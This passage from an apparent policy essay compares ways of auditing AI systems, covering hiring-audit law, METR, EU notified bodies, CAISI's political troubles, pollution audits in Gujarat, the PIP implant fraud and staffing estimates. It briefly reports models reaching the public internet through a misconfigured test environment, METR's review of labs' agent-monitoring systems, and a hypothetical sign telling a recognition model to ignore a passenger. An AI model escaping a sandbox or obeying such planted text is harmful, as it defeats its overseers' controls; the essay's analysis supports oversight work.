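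The required calculations cover only race and sex, so an auditor can also comply without checking whether the software rejects older or disabled applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the auditing company Eticas, collected audits made under the law while building software to automate them. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), lists the reliability of the data and the range of people covered among the law's problems. Eticas has a product to sell to employers who must comply, which might have given it a reason to praise the law instead. Some auditors do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, whose developers conduct such audits, adds criteria on the employer's governance and risk assessment.

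### How few employers posted an audit

The quality of the audits matters little if employers do not publish them. In the law's first six months, researchers found only 19 published audits linked to it. In a larger study, *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

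The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated hiring tools, and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs, for instance because a human makes the final decision. The law lets employers decide this for themselves, and those that decide they are exempt don't have to say so. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because someone looking at a website with no audit on it cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

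Employers also have an incentive not to publish, because a rejected applicant may use a published ratio of, say, 0.72 in a lawsuit. An employer that publishes nothing risks a first penalty of $500, and only if someone complains and the city can show that the law applies.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had checked 32 companies itself and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

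Requiring approved auditors would have changed these results little. Licensing would have made the 18 reports more trustworthy, but it would not have produced more of them. The city needed a way to identify which employers used the tools, such as a public register, and inspectors who looked for violations without waiting for a complaint. A law that provided both might have worked reasonably well even with unlicensed auditors, because researchers and journalists would have had more published audits to compare.

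### Quick, inventive and easy to ignore

Private auditors can start work without waiting for legislation. METR published its first review of the Opus 4.6 report a month after the date on Anthropic's draft. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, more than three years after the AI Act came into force. If the accord's signatories meet their deadline, six large developers will have external auditors before most EU countries have approved any notified bodies for AI.

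Private evaluators can also try methods that no standard yet describes. METR has tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside the companies, and has investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. In October 2026 it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A notified body works from legal requirements, which don't cover any of these subjects. CAISI could study them, but its published evaluations have concentrated on models rather than on what happens inside AI companies.

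The same freedom means that nobody has to check whether an evaluator is competent before it handles a dangerous model. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed incidents at outside evaluators that were testing its models' hacking abilities. A misconfigured test environment had let models reach the public internet. OpenAI promised to review its approach and to help independent labs test more safely. An approved laboratory could make the same mistake, but the authority that approved it could investigate and suspend it. In this case OpenAI, whose models had reached the internet, also decided what its evaluators should do differently.

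Developers also influence the methods. In May 2026, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* recommended ways to design outside tests, explaining that many earlier tests had treated models as chatbots. The advice is useful because a model working as an agent may behave quite differently when it has tools and a long task. But it comes from a company that the tests are meant to check, and an evaluator that wants early access to the next model has a reason to follow it.

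A private auditor has no power over a developer that disagrees with it, whereas a notified body can withhold a certificate. When METR found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate, it could publish its objections and wait for the company to revise the report.

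## Can an assessor stay independent of those who pay or direct it?

METR, notified bodies and CAISI all have some reason to soften a bad finding. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission to see an unreleased model. Although a notified body can demand a provider's training data, it hopes the provider will come back with its next product. CAISI earns nothing from developers, but politicians can replace its director.

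Dependence on paying clients is the easier problem to study, because many industries let companies choose their own inspectors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides the best evidence, from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat requires yearly environmental audits of factories that could pollute heavily. The state regulator approved the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own, much as an AI provider chooses a notified body.

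Government approval had not made the auditors honest. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot from chimneys, but independent teams that repeated the measurements found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which would be unlikely if they had measured carefully.

The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers, working with the regulator, put about half of them under new rules for two years and chose which ones at random. Under the new rules:

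- Each factory got an auditor at random and could not pick another.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of proper measurement.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. Firms that audited factories in both groups at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new rules. So the reform worked by changing auditors' incentives, not by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

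The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a factory from the middle of the range to cleaner than about 58% of the others. The dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

The factories got all the new rules together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without re-checks might have left auditors free to report honestly but with no reason to visit the factories.

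### Would the same rules work for AI?

The airport's supplier can choose any notified body approved for biometrics. Suppose a laboratory expects future work from suppliers worth B, and would lose it by getting a reputation for refusing certificates. If it passes a bad system instead, there is a probability q that someone finds out, and a penalty P if they do. Leniency pays when:

B > q × P

If B is €300,000 and the authority re-checks 2% of assessments, the penalty has to exceed €15 million before honesty pays. If it re-checks 20%, €1.5 million is enough. With random assignment, suppliers can't reward a lenient laboratory with more work, so B falls to almost nothing and even a small penalty will do. (The sums are invented, and the formula leaves out professional pride, which keeps many assessors honest when nobody is watching.)

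The formula also suggests that who chooses the assessor matters more than who pays it. A laboratory has little temptation to favour the supplier paying it if the supplier had no say in hiring it and cannot drop it next time. The EU has partly adopted this arrangement for the systems that the AI Office supervises, where the Commission picks the notified body and the provider pays it. The supplier of the airport's system both picks and pays the notified body if it did not also build the underlying general-purpose model.

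The six companies in the White House Accord will also choose their own auditors. Firms did the same under the old Gujarat system, but they chose from a state list, whereas no authority has approved the Accord companies' auditors. The companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, but so few firms can do the work that a random draw might give a company an auditor that had just worked for its closest rival.

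Re-checks are harder to copy in audits of frontier developers. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a week later and compare the readings, and someone could run the airport's software again on new photographs. But two honest auditors might disagree about whether a developer's controls "are working", so a second opinion that differed from the first would not prove that either was biased.

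### The PIP breast implants

An assessor may also fail because its client lies and it doesn't look hard enough to notice. The standard European example is Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received its implants.

PIP hired the German notified body TÜV Rheinland in 1997 to assess its quality system, which EU law required before the company could put the CE mark on its implants. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice, and staff hid the industrial silicone before they arrived. The auditors read documents from PIP that described the approved gel. In those years, they did not test any implants or examine the company's business records.

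French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted telling employees to hide the truth from TÜV Rheinland, and a court in Marseille sentenced him to four years in prison for fraud.

PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, and courts did not need to find a corrupt motive to criticize the assessor's work, so it would be unfair to conclude that it went easy on PIP to keep its fee. But an assessor paid by its client has little to gain from a surprise visit or a search through invoices, because these take more work, annoy the customer and, in most factories, turn up nothing. Article 31 of the AI Act bars notified bodies from consultancy and from economic ties to providers, but it would not change this incentive because it allows the ordinary fee.

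### Can an injured person sue the assessor?

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that its auditors would have noticed the fraud if they had looked at delivery notes and invoices, which would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a question from Germany's Federal Court of Justice about the law on medical devices. It held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies do their work to protect patients, but that national law determined whether a patient could get damages from one.

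Under the ruling, a notified body has to examine a company's records once it has evidence of a problem, but that evidence may be in those same records. A notified body that makes little effort will therefore rarely find anything that obliges it to do more.

National courts then went in different directions:

| Court | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial court, Toulon | 2013 | TÜV Rheinland liable |
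| Court of appeal, Aix-en-Provence | 2015 | Not liable |
| German Federal Court of Justice (Schmitt) | June 2017 | Claim dismissed |
| French Court of Cassation | October 2018 | Aix ruling overturned, case sent to Paris |
| German Federal Court of Justice (a health insurer's claim) | February 2020 | A notified body can in principle owe patients damages; lower court must reconsider |
| Court of appeal, Paris | May 2021 | TÜV Rheinland was negligent |

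By 2021, Germany's highest civil court and a French appeal court had both accepted that a notified body can be liable to people who never hired it. This gives notified bodies for AI a reason to be careful, since a traveller injured by guards after a false match could try the same argument. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry insurance but does not give injured people a claim against them, so the outcome would again depend on national law.

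In the formula above, though, a lawsuit is an unlikely and slow penalty. The Paris judgment came 11 years after inspectors discovered the fraud. A manager deciding this week whether to send an auditor to a factory unannounced may not think that far ahead.

### What changed for medical devices

EU lawmakers responded by writing into law much of what TÜV Rheinland had not done. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 required notified bodies to audit manufacturers at least once a year and to visit unannounced at least once every five years. On the unannounced visit, they had to test samples of the product or check how the manufacturer made it. The same lead auditor generally could not audit a manufacturer for more than three years in a row, which gave the two less time to become friendly. The Commission and experts from other countries also joined national authorities in examining the notified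 bodies themselves.

Annex VII of the AI Act calls for periodic audits but has no rules on unannounced audits or on rotating auditors. The maker of a surgical robot is also subject to the stricter medical device rules, but the supplier of the airport's face recognition is not.

A supplier could exploit advance notice much as PIP did. Suppose it has a certificate for one version of its software but has installed a newer one at the airport that runs faster and produces more false matches among older women. With two weeks' warning, it could reinstall the certified version. An auditor who arrived unannounced could compare the installed software with the certified copy in a few minutes. The Act does not forbid unannounced visits, so a notified body could require them in its contract if it was willing to lose suppliers to competitors that did not.

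### Boeing's own inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers do part of its certification work. Those at Boeing act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them and controls their careers. They did much of the work when the FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

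A congressional committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information about the software from the FAA. It also cited a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did delegated work for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Delegation was one cause of the crashes, along with design errors and commercial haste. Congress kept delegation, but in December 2020 it passed a law that gave the FAA a say in choosing these employees and prohibited the company from interfering with their work.

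### CAISI and the White House

A government laboratory avoids most of this because developers do not pay it. But its superiors may have their own reasons to want a particular result, or no result at all.

In November 2026, an Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics told the reporter that the administration might politicize decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or mute the center's findings to please the industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

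Two anonymous sources are reasonable evidence that someone made the request, but they cannot establish what followed. An official who can suggest which models to test first, or ask for another month before a report goes out, has a good deal of influence even if nobody alters a test score. An informal arrangement is also hard to oversee, because there may be no written record of who can give which instructions.

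The center had already lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His previous job raised a legitimate question about whether he could impartially judge models from Anthropic and its rivals, but he could have left those decisions to colleagues.

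His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, nobody gave a reason. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote that Fall had resigned but also cited reports that the White House had ousted him. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been running the center. An acting director with another full-time job is probably not in a strong position to argue with the White House.

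### What did CAISI stop publishing?

On June 9, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and the instruction came amid concern that criminals could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue testing internally.

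Later accounts often describe this as a complete halt. The Associated Press wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, because NIST published several reports between those dates:

| Kind of work | After June 9, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluations of Chinese models | GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, GLM-5.3 on September 17; none since |
| Scores of American models | Included in those reports for comparison |
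| Findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship | None in the GLM-5.2 report; reportedly ended |
| Separate reports on American models tested before release | None in NIST's list of updates |
| Guidance for other evaluators | Continued, with the draft on uplift in November |
| Testing inside the government | Continued, according to Transformer |

There may well have been a short pause. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so someone was still editing it more than five weeks after the reported instruction. UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed, dated July 23. Either the instruction never covered Chinese models, or officials made exceptions.

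President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. Khanna complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped doing so, and the GLM-5.2 report indeed covers ability, hacking, agent security and safeguards but not censorship. But CAISI's benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, did not cover censorship either, so the change may have started before the June instruction and had a different cause.

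Since 2025, CAISI had mostly published evaluations of Chinese models. It had no regular series of reports on American models for the June instruction to end, but the instruction may have prevented one from starting, just as more developers were agreeing to tests. The public can now read about the weaknesses of Chinese models in detail, while American models appear mainly as the better-scoring comparison. Even if every number is right, this selection can make American models look safer than they are.

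Complaints came from both parties. In a June 26 letter, Republican Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the National Security Agency and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

### The dispute over the testing framework

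The public also cannot read the rules for the voluntary testing that the executive order set up. The White House finished the framework around August 1 but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on September 1. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group's account of the case, that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products. This overstates the framework's formal power, since it is voluntary, but Transformer reports that the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

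The government soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

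On October 30, the government said it would withhold all 30 of the records it had found, 60 pages in total. It did have to supply an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes:

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal deliberations.
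- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated May 24, is the only record it identified on the legal authority for the framework. It withheld this to protect presidential communications and legal advice.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages telling AI developers which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model. The government said they were based on confidential customer lists.

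The messages listed in the index run from June 25 to September 17, so officials were clearing partners for early access more than a month before they finished the framework. The lists also seem to have started from companies' own customers, which would give developers some influence over who gets early access.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because developers could train for a published benchmark and hackers could target the trusted partners on a published list. How an attacker would benefit from knowing a company's rights and duties under a voluntary program, or the program's legal basis, is less clear. The government could perhaps have released those parts and blacked out the rest, but it said that no part could reasonably be separated. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

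### Could closeness to the White House help?

According to an Associated Press story on ABC News, some people argue that the new reporting arrangement could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center's budget is small.

The events of June support them. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted it, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer reports that the tests had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI had more distance from the White House at that point, and the people making the decision gave it little attention.

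Britain's institute also shows that an evaluator can work close to political leaders and still publish its results. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Yet the institute regularly publishes results on American models, and developers' own reports list vulnerabilities it found.

Testers should talk to the White House, since someone there may have to decide what to do about a dangerous model. The problem with the American arrangement is that the reporting line to the White House became more direct while the director's post was vacant and reports on American models stayed private. If the center could publish its findings on a fixed schedule, the president's staff could hear them first without being able to suppress them.

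### Protecting an assessor from clients and from politicians

Most of the remedies for dependence on a client have a political counterpart:

| Safeguard | Against pressure from a client | Against pressure from politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Control over who does the job | A public authority assigns the assessor | The head serves a fixed term and can be dismissed only for misconduct |
| Money | A common fund pays a flat fee | The legislature sets the budget several years ahead |
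| A second look | Someone repeats a random sample of the work | A tester outside the government's control repeats it |
| Publicity | The assessor must report refusals and withdrawals to the authority | A law requires publication, and courts can enforce it |

The measures in the middle column are easier to put into practice. A state that wants honest pollution audits can impose the Gujarat rules on factories and auditors because it has power over both. The measures in the right-hand column require a government to restrict itself, and someone else has to notice if it breaks those restrictions.

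The EU protects one kind of assessor from dismissal at will. When police want a biometric system that needs outside assessment, the AI Act steers the work toward data protection authorities. EU law guarantees their independence, and governments can dismiss their members only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job. With that protection, the White House could not have removed Burns after four days without showing one of those grounds. Congress would find the protection hard to copy because the Supreme Court has, since 2020, narrowed lawmakers' power to shield senior officials from dismissal by the president.

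A duty to publish would interfere less with the president's powers, but it can also fail. Congress created the Pentagon's weapons-testing office in 1983, and the law requires it to publish an unclassified version of its annual report. In August 2026, two Democrats in Congress protested in a letter that the reports had disappeared from the testing office's website (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Defense News, 2026) also describes a legal obligation to post them online. Because of the law, the lawmakers could name the rule the Pentagon was breaking, while CAISI's critics could only ask why it had changed its habits.

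A bill before Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law. Transformer argues that this would help insulate CAISI from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish it. Legal status alone would not make CAISI's reports public, so Congress would also need to specify what it must publish and how soon.

Publishing results routinely also helps. NIST has posted face recognition results for so long, and for so many developers, that a missing algorithm would cause complaints within days. CAISI decides case by case which models to write about, so outsiders cannot tell a suppressed report from one that nobody planned. It could publish a list of the models it has tested, even if some results had to stay secret.

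Working with a foreign partner also offers some protection. Britain's institute had its own copy of the Kimi K3 results in July, so officials in Washington could not have kept them private by instructing CAISI alone. This protection works best for Chinese models that anyone can download. To test an unreleased American model, the British institute needs the developer's consent, and a developer that disliked its last report could refuse.

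## Which arrangement has the staff, skill and access to do the work?

Britain's AI Security Institute helped produce results on Kimi K3 within a week of the model's launch because it has the staff and computers to test a large model quickly. CAISI gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News, or about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

### What government evaluators can spend

The $55 million cited in some accounts of the 2026 budget covers all of NIST's AI research and measurement. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the explanatory statement for the spending law, which sets aside at least $55 million for that work and "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI. President Trump signed the law on January 23, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

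NIST's budget office puts CAISI's 2026 budget slightly higher, at $11 million, and the president's request for 2027 at $28 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered up to $15 million, part of which would have to pay for a grant program on AI chip security. The 2027 budget year began in October without a final decision. Temporary funding runs out on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. CAISI therefore still does not know how many people it can hire.

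NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 82 full-time equivalents and $56 million for all the agency's AI work in 2026. At the same cost per person, CAISI's $11 million would pay for about 16 people. This estimate is rough, because evaluators need a lot of computing power and other agencies can lend staff. The 2027 request would add 34 positions and $17 million to NIST's AI work. CAISI's budget would grow by the same amount, so most of the new positions would presumably be there.

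The British institute reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff that year, but only some of them evaluate models. ABC News reports that OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money.

### The backlog in medical devices

Nobody can yet count notified bodies' AI assessment staff, because member states have probably designated very few such bodies, if any. The best guide is what happened with medical devices. The 2017 regulation that followed the PIP scandal made every notified body apply for designation again under stricter rules, and the first was designated almost two years later.

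| Date | Notified bodies with the new designation |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | 1 |
| May 2021, when the rules began to apply | 20 |
| January 2023 | 36 |
| 2025 | About 50 |

Manufacturers typically waited 13 to 18 months for a certificate. By October 2022 they had submitted about 8,100 applications and received about 2,000 certificates. At the average pace since May 2021, the notified bodies would have needed more than four years to process the remaining applications. Manufacturers were partly responsible for the delays, because many applied late or sent incomplete files.

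Lawmakers postponed deadlines several times. A correction in 2019 gave makers of some low-risk devices until 2024. In 2020, during the pandemic, lawmakers delayed the main starting date by a year. In 2023, with more than 20,000 old certificates due to expire by May 2024, they extended that deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. They also extended deadlines twice under the law on diagnostic tests, which has its own notified bodies.

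Biometric systems will probably face a shorter queue under the AI Act than medical devices do, because there are far fewer of them. But the maker of an AI surgical robot will join the existing medical queue, and its assessor will have an extra law to apply. A shortage of assessors can also weaken a law, because officials must then either keep useful products off the market or let unassessed ones stay on it. Officials have repeatedly let unassessed medical devices stay on the market.

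### Private evaluators

Private evaluators of frontier models are also small. METR has dozens of staff and had access to OpenAI's o3 for about three weeks before its release in April 2025. CAISI spent about as long evaluating GLM-5.2.

A private evaluator can usually hire faster and pay more than a government laboratory, which matters because both compete with AI companies for the same people. Large accountancy and security firms already employ thousands of people who check company procedures and computer networks, but few of them could judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. The six companies in the White House Accord should therefore find it easier to hire someone to check their procedures than to test their models.

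### Who can see what

Skilled staff also need access to secrets, and the arrangements differ in which secrets they can reach:

| Assessor | Classified knowledge | Model internals | Company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and the NSA | Yes | Only what the developer agrees to provide | Only what the developer agrees to provide |
| Britain's institute | Yes, through other parts of government | Only what the developer agrees to provide | Only what the developer agrees to provide |
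| EU AI Office | Little of its own | Can demand access, including source code | Can demand documents |
| Notified body | No | Only after trying other methods | Technical documentation, quality records and, where needed, training data |
| Private evaluator | Rarely | Whatever its contract allows | Whatever its contract allows |

No assessor in the table has a legal right to all three kinds of access. CAISI and the NSA cannot demand to see how a developer trained its model, and a notified body that can demand the training data has no intelligence agency to consult about threats. The middle column matters less for open-weight models.

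### Nine industries and their inspectors

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at how other industries divide this work. They chose nine cases, eight American and one European:

- safety certification of civil aircraft
- software used as a medical device
- approval of radio devices
- audits of public companies' accounts
- credit ratings of securities
- cybersecurity at nuclear power plants
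- cybersecurity in the electricity grid
- cybersecurity at defense contractors
- large online platforms, under EU law

For each case they asked who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Each could be the company's own staff, an auditor the company selects, an auditor the state appoints, or a public body. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the state checks the auditors.

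The researchers then scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on features such as the harm to outsiders if something goes wrong, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of verifying a company's claims, and the sensitivity of the information an auditor would see. They call these four features together "criticality". Since nobody measures most of them directly, the researchers used substitutes, such as the length of technical standards for uncertainty and official secrecy rules for sensitivity. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where criticality was high and a few companies dominated the market.

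From this pattern they derived a three-step logic for deciding who should audit:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If the possible harm is severe or poorly understood, or if the evidence is sensitive or hard to verify, use a public body or an auditor that the state appoints.

2. If it is less critical, ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them cheaply. Where there are many audits and little secret information, private auditors can usually do the work.

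3. Choose the auditor whose characteristics fit the answers.

A public body is probably better suited to testing whether a frontier model could help someone make a nerve agent, because the harm would be grave, no standard test exists, and a list of the model's most useful answers would itself be dangerous. A private firm could check whether the developer has a working procedure for reporting accidents, since that requires interviews and documents but no weapons knowledge.

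Stein and colleagues recommend this division for frontier AI. Public bodies should be directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those that examine a model's internal workings as well as its inputs and outputs. Private auditors, under public oversight, could check companies' governance and most of their security, and run standard benchmarks. The study doesn't cover audits of particular products, but its reasoning fits the AI Act's treatment of biometric systems. The researchers would let a company choose its own auditor only where people understand the risks and the test is standardized. The Act likewise gives a biometric provider a choice only when it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications.

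### Does the logic settle the question?

The study shows how industries are organized but, as the researchers acknowledge, does not measure whether their audits work. Aviation is one of the study's main examples of public control, yet Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. A government that adopted aviation's division of labor could repeat its mistakes.

A bigger difficulty is that applying the logic requires an estimate of how dangerous AI is. Averaged over all the scored features, nuclear cybersecurity gets 2.66, aviation 2.43, the electricity grid 1.86 and credit ratings 1.5. Frontier AI scores between 1.7 and 2.86, depending on how the technology develops. Two people could therefore follow the three steps correctly and reach different answers. Someone at the low end would regulate AI rather like the electricity grid, where private parties do most of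 the auditing, while someone at the high end would want more public control than at a nuclear plant.

The logic still helps with individual tests, because the disagreement is mostly about how much harm AI could do. People can disagree about that and still agree that a list of working attack methods is sensitive, or that nobody has standardized the search for hidden abilities.

### How many inspectors would AI need?

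Stein and colleagues estimated staffing in two ways. They first counted the public employees who do auditing work in each industry and scaled the number to an AI industry with $25 billion in US revenue, its size in 2024. For aviation, they counted 1,822 people for $63 billion of revenue:

1,822 ÷ 63 × 25 ≈ 723 people

Their rounded results, with the auditors' right to information, are:

| Industry | Public auditing staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry | Access to information |
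|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | On demand |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | On demand |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | On demand |
| Electricity grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | If they suspect a problem |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 | Limited |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | Limited |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | If they suspect a problem |

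In aviation and medical devices, technical specialists make up 70–90% of the auditing staff. The medical device staff work for the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses devices itself.

The researchers conclude from these comparisons that a large jurisdiction such as the United States may need hundreds of public auditors for AI. The nuclear row is weak support for this because it divides a small staff by spending on cybersecurity for nuclear plants, whereas the aviation row divides by aircraft sales. The study's appendix puts that cybersecurity spending at $360 million, which would give about 2,500 people instead of 1,250–2,000. Because the market is so small, a slight change in its estimated size changes the result by hundreds of people.

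The second estimate starts from the tasks. Eleven experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits said how many people it would take to audit one model within one to three years, if the risks turned out to be high:

| Task | People needed |
|---|---|
| Collect evidence on the company's quality management | 1–3 for two to eight weeks |
| Run automated benchmarks | 1–3 for a week |
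| Have weapons specialists probe the model for dangerous help | 10–100 for a month |
| Draw out hidden abilities and tendencies, with full access to the model | 10–100 for a month |
| Study how people use the model | 10–100 for a month |
| Study its effects on society | 10–100 for a month |
| Judge the results of the model tests | 3–20 for a month |

The last five tasks take 43 to 420 months of work in total for each model. Doing them for the 30 major models a year in the earlier example of five developers would take about 110 to 1,050 people working full time. Even the low end is several times what CAISI's budget seems able to support. This may be why CAISI's public reports consist largely of benchmark scores, which one to three people can produce in a week.

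### What has changed since 2024

Revenue has proved a poor guide to staffing. The AI industry has grown far beyond $25 billion, but the number of frontier developers has hardly changed. At $100 billion, the aviation ratio would imply about 2,900 inspectors and the medical ratio about 650. Stein and colleagues warned that demand for audits might not match the industry's size, and the estimate based on tasks has held up better. Evaluators can now give much of the engineering to AI agents, which should reduce the labor for some tests, although a person still has to check that the agents tested the right thing.

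The European Commission has gained much of the access the study asked for. The United States has given CAISI a task like an aviation inspector's, but without the inspector's right to information on demand.

Stein and colleagues thought private firms could run benchmarks and public bodies should do the most sensitive tests. In practice, the division of labor has partly been the reverse. CAISI's published work is mostly benchmarks, while METR, a private body, has read unredacted company documents on the risk of sabotage. CAISI may do more sensitive work in secret. The accord is closer to the recommendation because outside auditors would check companies' controls, but it omits the public oversight meant to keep those auditors honest.

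Some of the study's other advice would still be cheap to follow. It suggests that public bodies keep a pool of accredited outside experts to call on when several developers release models at once, with industry fees covering part of the cost. It also recommends that public bodies see what private auditors learn, since companies with inside knowledge do not always share it, and cites oil companies' research on climate change as an example.

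### A four-year certificate and a six-month model

Critics of certification often argue that AI changes too fast for it. Suppose the supplier of the airport's face recognition builds its system on another company's model, which comes out in a new version every six months. A notified body certifies the system for four years. If the supplier installs every new version, it will replace the model seven times before the certificate expires. After the first six months, the original test results will no longer describe the model in use.

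Under the AI Act, a new model would probably count as a substantial modification and need a new assessment. Suppose each assessment takes 15 months, which is within the usual range for medical devices, and the supplier applies on the day each version appears. The airport would then always be using a model 15 to 21 months old, and the supplier would always have two or three applications in progress.

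A cheaper approach would be to assess the company and the system fully once, then repeat only the important tests on each new version. If a full assessment takes 60 days of an assessor's time and a retest takes eight, the choices compare like this:

| Approach | Assessor's time over four years | Age of the model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Certify one version and keep it | 60 days | 15 months, rising to 63 |
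| Assess every version fully | 480 days | 15 to 21 months |
| Assess fully once, then retest each new version | 116 days | 1 to 7 months, if a retest takes a month |

The working days are invented, but the ranking would stay the same with quite different numbers. Most of what a notified body reads about a company does not change every six months, though the error rates might. The argument about pace is therefore a strong objection to repeating the whole assessment for every version, but a weak objection to having an outside assessor.

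The Act may not permit the third approach here, because its exception for planned changes requires the supplier to describe them in advance, and the supplier could hardly do that for another company's next model. Retests can also miss new kinds of failure. A later version might be able to read, and a passenger might get past it by holding up a sign telling it to ignore him. Testing with the notified body's old set of photographs would not reveal this, so someone would have to spend part of each retest looking for abilities the previous version lacked.

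### Jake Taylor's case for public testing tools

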